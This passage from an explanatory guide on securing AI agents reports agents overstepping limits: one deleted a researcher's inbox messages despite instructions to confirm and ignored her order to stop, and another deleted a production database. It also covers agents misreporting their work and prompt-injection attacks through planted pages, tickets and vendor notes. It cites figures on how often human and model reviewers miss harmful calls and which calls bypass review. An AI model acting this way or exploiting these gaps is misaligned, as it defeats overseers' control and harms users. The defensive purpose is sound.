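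The protection can fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a coordinating agent had to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. Each agent used CaMeL, but the coordinator included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user, and its planning model added a step to email the attacker.

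Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents send each other instructions and untrusted data separately. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. The fix made the agents less useful, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

### Data labels in products

Microsoft has put a related idea into products, although it still calls the feature experimental. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the feature, which was added in May 2026 to Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Each piece of content has one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may see it. The agent can still plan as it goes, but before a sensitive tool runs, the harness checks the labels of everything the agent has read. GitHub's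 MCP server can now supply these labels, and GitHub's command-line coding assistant has experimental support for them.

The labels can prevent leaks without any attacker. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to answer his unread email. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has asked a question. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

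{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The harness therefore won't send the reply to Marco without asking Alex.

Labels are only as reliable as the rules for assigning them. The Agent Framework treats a tool as trusted and public if the builder forgets to label it. GitHub's server labels private repositories as trusted, so it would also apply that label to a false page that someone wrote there with a stolen account. Once the agent has read something untrusted, the rest of its run counts as untrusted unless the builder removes that content. In the shop, one ticket could stop the agent from changing any setting that requires trusted input.

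### How restrictions limit the search

AgentDojo may understate how much restrictions hinder an agent, because almost all of its tasks can be planned in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in which the agent has to react to what it finds, such as a checkout page that tells it to log in first. The table compares GPT-4o's results on both sets of tasks without the defence ("before") and with it ("after").

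| Defence and test | Tasks completed, before | Tasks completed, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | 84% | 77% | not given | none of the kind it targets |
| Progent on AgentDojo, GPT-4o | similar | similar | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent on part of AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL on AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
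| Progent on AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and Progent completed between 3% and 25%. A simpler defence, which picks the relevant tools at the start and removes the rest, cut GPT-4o's completion rate to 8.3% because it often removed tools that the agent needed later.

The zero for CaMeL may partly reflect its configuration. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn experiments because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tasks. But the main difficulty seems real, since a planner can't write a step for something it has no information about. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write branches for different situations before anything reads the screen, which helps only with situations the planner can predict.

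Small errors in a policy also add up over a long task. If the policy wrongly blocks each necessary call with probability e, and the agent can't work around a block, a task with n such calls succeeds with probability at most (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.05, that limit is 84% for AgentDojo's average of 3.5 steps and 69% for AgentDyn's 7.1. The fall from 53.3% to 6.7% would correspond to wrongly blocking about one necessary call in four.

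Removing a tool can also create a local optimum. Suppose the shop's agent has one tool that builds an index on a copy of the database and another that builds it in the live database. The first cuts the load time directly from 600 to 150 ms, while the second raises it to 1,100 ms before bringing it down to 150 ms. If the shop removes the first tool because swapping databases looks dangerous, the agent can still reach 150 ms, but every available step from 600 ms now makes the pages slower or leaves them unchanged. If the shop removes both, the agent can't get below 600 ms, even with a better search strategy or a fresh start.

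Agents are more likely to take a forbidden route when they have no permitted one, so the shop should try to leave a safe route to the same goal whenever it closes a harmful one. It should also run its normal tasks with and without the restrictions, and have someone read the log of blocked calls, where a rule like the one for baggage would stand out.

An agent's tools can have different limits for diagnosing a problem and for fixing it. For example, an agent investigating why pages are slow needs freedom to follow the evidence, but it needs only read-only tools. To fix the problem, it can call a tool that creates database indexes and accepts only the names of existing tables and columns. An injected instruction could still lead the agent to request a useless index, but it couldn't use that tool to delete or send anything.

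### The shop's agent with narrower tools

The shop can now rebuild its agent's tools. The index tool takes the name of a table and its columns. The harness then copies the database, builds the index on the copy, transfers any orders that arrived meanwhile, and swaps the copy in. The agent's own account can't delete anything, and its email tool can send messages only to staff addresses, in plain text without links.

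| Failure | With the new limits |
|---|---|
| Stays at 600 ms because starting an index slows the pages | Stopped if the agent tries the index tool, but a false note about indexes could still put it off |
| Deletes old orders to reach the target | Stopped |
| Drops the payment-tokens table because of a planted page | Stopped, but the agent can still advise an engineer to drop it |
| Emails the customer table to an outsider | Stopped |
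| Emails customer data to the wrong employee | Not stopped unless the agent also loses access to that data |
| Excludes slow pages from the load-time average | Stopped only if the settings tool can't change the monitoring |
| Builds useless indexes or chooses a poor cache size | Not stopped |
| Reports work it hasn't done | Not stopped |

Whether the limits stop the agent from deleting orders depends on how carefully the shop writes them. An account that can't delete rows may still be able to overwrite them with blanks. A settings tool might include an option that automatically removes orders after 30 days. If the agent could run its own commands on the copy of the database, it could delete the old orders there and then replace the original with the smaller copy. The shop should list the effects it wants to prevent, have an engineer try to cause each one with the agent's tools, and repeat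 this whenever a tool changes.

The agent can also do harm without exceeding its permissions. Every index takes up disk space and slows new orders slightly, because the database updates the index with each order. Forty unnecessary indexes could make the checkout slower than it was at the start. The shop can limit the agent to one new index a day and have the harness remove any that doesn't reduce the load time.

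False content is harder to guard against because it can lead to a call that every rule permits. A planted runbook page might recommend an 800-megabyte cache, which works on a quiet afternoon but overloads the server during a sale. If that size is within the allowed range, the tool will accept it. A rule check can sometimes require evidence from another source, for example by rejecting a new index unless the database's log shows slow queries on that table. This isn't possible when the page is the only evidence.

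None of these restrictions covers what the agent tells people. Narisetty and colleagues point out that limits on actions don't prevent misleading summaries, and CaMeL's design explicitly excludes such harm from its scope. The shop's email limit wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the planted page's claim to an engineer, because the engineer's address is permitted.

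## Decide which actions must wait for approval

The shop's agent can no longer drop tables, so when a table really is unused, an engineer has to drop it. The shop could instead return that tool to the agent and require approval for each use. This suits actions that are too useful to forbid but too dangerous for the agent to take alone. It depends on the reviewer noticing when a request is wrong, and studies of how well people do this are discouraging.

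### How an approval gate works

When the agent proposes a call that needs approval, the harness saves the call and shows it to a reviewer, along with its expected effects. The harness runs the call only if the reviewer allows it. If the reviewer refuses, the harness returns the refusal to the agent as the tool's result, and the agent can try something else or stop.

The harness must run exactly the call that the reviewer saw, so any change to the call's arguments should start a new request. While the request waits, a program might start using a table that the call affects, so the harness should repeat its checks just before it runs the call. If nobody answers, the harness should treat the request as refused.

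An agent may act without approval even when it has been told to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who had told her agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

It is relatively easy to hold tool calls until they are approved. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a test of agents that control physical machines, in which an approval gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. Without the gate, every such request went through. But the approvals were generated at random, so the test shows only that the software works.

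### Which actions to hold

The shop should decide which actions need approval first by whether it can undo them, and then by how much they affect. A wrong setting on one page does less damage than the same setting on the whole site.

It also matters who would bear the harm. The gym member in Australia could have approved his agent's plan to cancel a stranger's place on the waiting list, but the stranger would still have lost the place. If an action could hurt customers, someone responsible for those customers should review it, and that may not be the person who gave the agent its task.

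Finally, the harness should check whether untrusted content could have influenced the call. A change to the cache is routine when the agent has read only metrics, but it should be reviewed if the agent has just read a customer's ticket.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends requiring confirmation for actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. It also recommends giving the agent reversible alternatives, such as drafts and dry runs, so that fewer actions need confirmation.

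For the shop, the result might look like this:

| Proposed action | Can the shop undo it? | Who would bear the harm? | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the metrics | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Runs it |
| Change the cache size within its usual range | Yes | Customers, briefly | Runs it, unless the agent has read a ticket |
| Build an index on a copy of the database | Yes | Customers, slightly | Runs it, once a day at most |
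| Drop a table | Only from a backup | Customers and the shop | Holds it |
| Email one customer | No | That customer | Holds it |
| Email the customer table to an outsider | No | Every customer | Refuses it |

The last action needs no approval step because nobody should ever approve it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes similar levels in OpenAI's web agent Operator, which asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

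A gate that holds only irreversible actions may hold very few. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million tool calls by customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. But Claude judged each call in isolation, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to reverse. An agent that writes to customers all day would make irreversible calls at a much higher rate.

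### Approving actions, approving plans and watching

A reviewer who approves each action sees the exact call but may not see how it fits into the task. Approving every action also becomes impractical as tasks get longer. In Anthropic's data, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

Approving a plan takes fewer decisions than approving each action, and it lets the reviewer judge whether the whole approach makes sense. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. An engineer might approve "find unused tables and drop them" without knowing which tables the agent will drop.

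People do seem to engage more with plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run a single action. This doesn't show that they catch more dangers in plans, because a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, and a plan gives the user more to disagree with.

Another option is to let the agent work while a person watches and can interrupt. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move towards this. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each action but intervening when something goes wrong.

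That is plausible, but they aren't necessarily stopping harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who turn off approvals also have more reason to interrupt, since they can no longer correct the agent by refusing a request.

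In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Yet they reported noticing fewer of these designs than when they worked alone, because they followed the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

Watching can't prevent a fast, irreversible action. The PocketOS agent deleted the production database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone reading the log to stop it. The shop can combine the three methods by having an engineer approve the plan for any large change, holding for approval the few calls that could do serious harm, and letting the engineer watch the rest.

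### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue sets in when people have approved so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it independently. It can affect even someone who sees only one request.

Many people who tire of approval requests turn them off. Of the 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Some reports had both problems.

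The approval rate people quote most often is weaker evidence of careless approval than it looks, because most requests are harmless. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, or 93% in an earlier count, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. But if one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

In a more informative experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

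Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. It is a less likely explanation for the low rate at the start. Testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and engineers might be more careful with their own company's database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for replacing these prompts with a model.

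In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who had very few decisions to make. Each used a coding agent on six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

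Six tasks are too few for the number of requests to explain the missed defects. Some participants probably lacked the skill to find the defects, since beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. But the participants' high confidence suggests that many accepted the passing tests as sufficient evidence. Participants who missed a defect also spent about half as long on the task as those who found one.

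A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the tests had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but one bad incident may not keep the shop's reviewers alert for long.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code is in that file, so the reviewer needs to know what the command would change.

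A proposed call can look safe when the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy individual invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the earlier steps show that the file contains individual invoices.

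Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests, with 20 people for each. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
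| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the auditor, the last version would state that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it, with links to the logged steps that support this.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from organising that information could be due to chance, because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether or not the information was organised.

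Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests in a short session where half of all requests were harmful. They would probably miss a larger share in real use, where harmful requests are rare.

A clearer display can also create false confidence. In a study of 12 people, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster than with the existing display but were barely more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

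### Fewer requests

If people tire of approval requests, the harness can send fewer by running the agent in a sandbox, because actions inside the sandbox don't need approval. In its internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%.

But people don't necessarily review requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. For another group, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task.

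People who saw all 18 requests blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, and those who saw ten blocked 53.9%. The filter hadn't missed anything, but it hadn't made people more suspicious. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, so even 18 requests may have been too few to tire anyone. Some participants may also have liked the extra actions; most participants approved a phone call to the airport that the task didn't require.

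A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. It blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and members chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of them joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't perfect.

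### A model as the reviewer

A second model can review calls instead of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a reviewer step by step:

1. Tools that only read run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because version control can reverse them.
2. For any other call, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If it blocks the call, it looks at the same evidence again, reasons about it at length, and makes the final decision.
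4. If the call stays blocked, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain injected instructions. The drawback is that if the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't check whether the number came from a database or the agent made it up.

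Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Excessive actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer check runs only on calls that the quick check has blocked, so it can release those calls but can't catch any that the quick check allowed. It therefore reduces false alarms but increases misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for excessive actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

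In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but inferred too much permission from something the user had said, a mistake people could easily make too. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen, while the testers blocked 13.6%. If the testers had also checked the 116 commands that the model allowed, the total blocked would have risen only from 937 to 943, because they refused just 6 of them.

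The miss rate depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to fool the reviewer, which missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test in which 81% of the risky actions got through. That test used 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, and many of the risky changes were file edits, which skip the reviewer. Builders who rely on such a reviewer should therefore check which calls never reach it.

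A model reviewer can also make prompt injection less likely to succeed. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic review. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate for recent Claude models without auto mode was already 0.09%.

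In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include dropping one of the shop's tables.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the shop's agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are harmful. A filter catches 80% of the harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It passes

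10 × 0.8 + 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 108

calls to an engineer, 8 of them harmful. An engineer who spots 90% of these stops about 7. Without the filter, the engineer sees all 10,000, gets tired, and spots perhaps 20% of the harmful ones, which stops 2.

Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the best display. At that rate, 108 requests take about an hour and 10,000 take about 92 hours.

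Let m be the share of harmful calls that the filter misses, and r the share of those it passes on that the reviewer spots. The number stopped is then

10(1 − m)r.

The filter's advantage disappears when 10(1 − m) × 0.9 = 2, which gives m ≈ 0.78. The table also shows what happens if the reviewer doesn't become more careful when there are fewer requests:

| Harmful calls the filter misses | Harmful calls the reviewer sees | Stopped if the reviewer spots 90% | Stopped if the reviewer still spots 20% |
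|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 8 | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 78% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

A filter that misses 81%, as one did in the test Machine Heart reported, would do slightly worse than the tired engineer. The last column is more worrying, because Yan's participants were no better at blocking excessive actions when they saw fewer requests. If that holds for the shop, passing only the filter's alarms to a person would save time but stop fewer harmful calls than having the person review every call, even if the filter misses very few.

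The 90% is also optimistic. Anthropic's testers managed only 17% early in a session, and at that rate the engineer would stop 1.4 of the 8 harmful calls that the filter had flagged. If the harness blocked every flagged call, it would stop all 8, along with 100 harmless ones. A reviewer can release those harmless calls, but a careless reviewer also releases most of the harmful ones. For actions that the shop can't undo, the harness should therefore block flagged calls by default and let the agent look for another way. The engineer then needs to review only the calls for which the agent has no alternative.

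False alarms use up the reviewer's attention. If the filter raised them on 8.5% of harmless calls, as Anthropic's quick check did, the engineer would see 857 requests, and only one in 107 would be harmful instead of about one in 13. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make an agent less safe. Attackers can also manipulate approval requests, for example by hiding a harmful one among many harmless ones.

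The shop can measure r for its own engineers by occasionally adding a fake dangerous request to the queue. Approving it should do nothing except record the mistake.

### Harm that a gate lets through

A reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary can't catch errors in it. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent ordering food logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two items. The harness should therefore build the approval request from its own records of tool calls and results.

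Accurate records don't help if the reviewer relies on the same false document as the agent. An engineer who checks the request against the poisoned runbook will approve dropping the payment-tokens table, so the request should include the database's log of recent queries.

Some of an agent's choices aren't tool calls, so the approval gate never checks them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether monitoring software can find important decisions that an agent made during a long task without showing them to the user. These include assumptions the agent made where the instructions were incomplete. If the shop's agent assumes that "load time" means the home page only, every call it makes may look reasonable while the checkout stays slow.

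An approval gate also can't show that the agent has missed a better solution. If the agent stops once pages load in 600 ms, it makes no further tool call for the harness to hold. A reviewer can also create a local optimum by refusing an index build because it slows the pages at first. The approval request should also give the expected load time once the index is complete.
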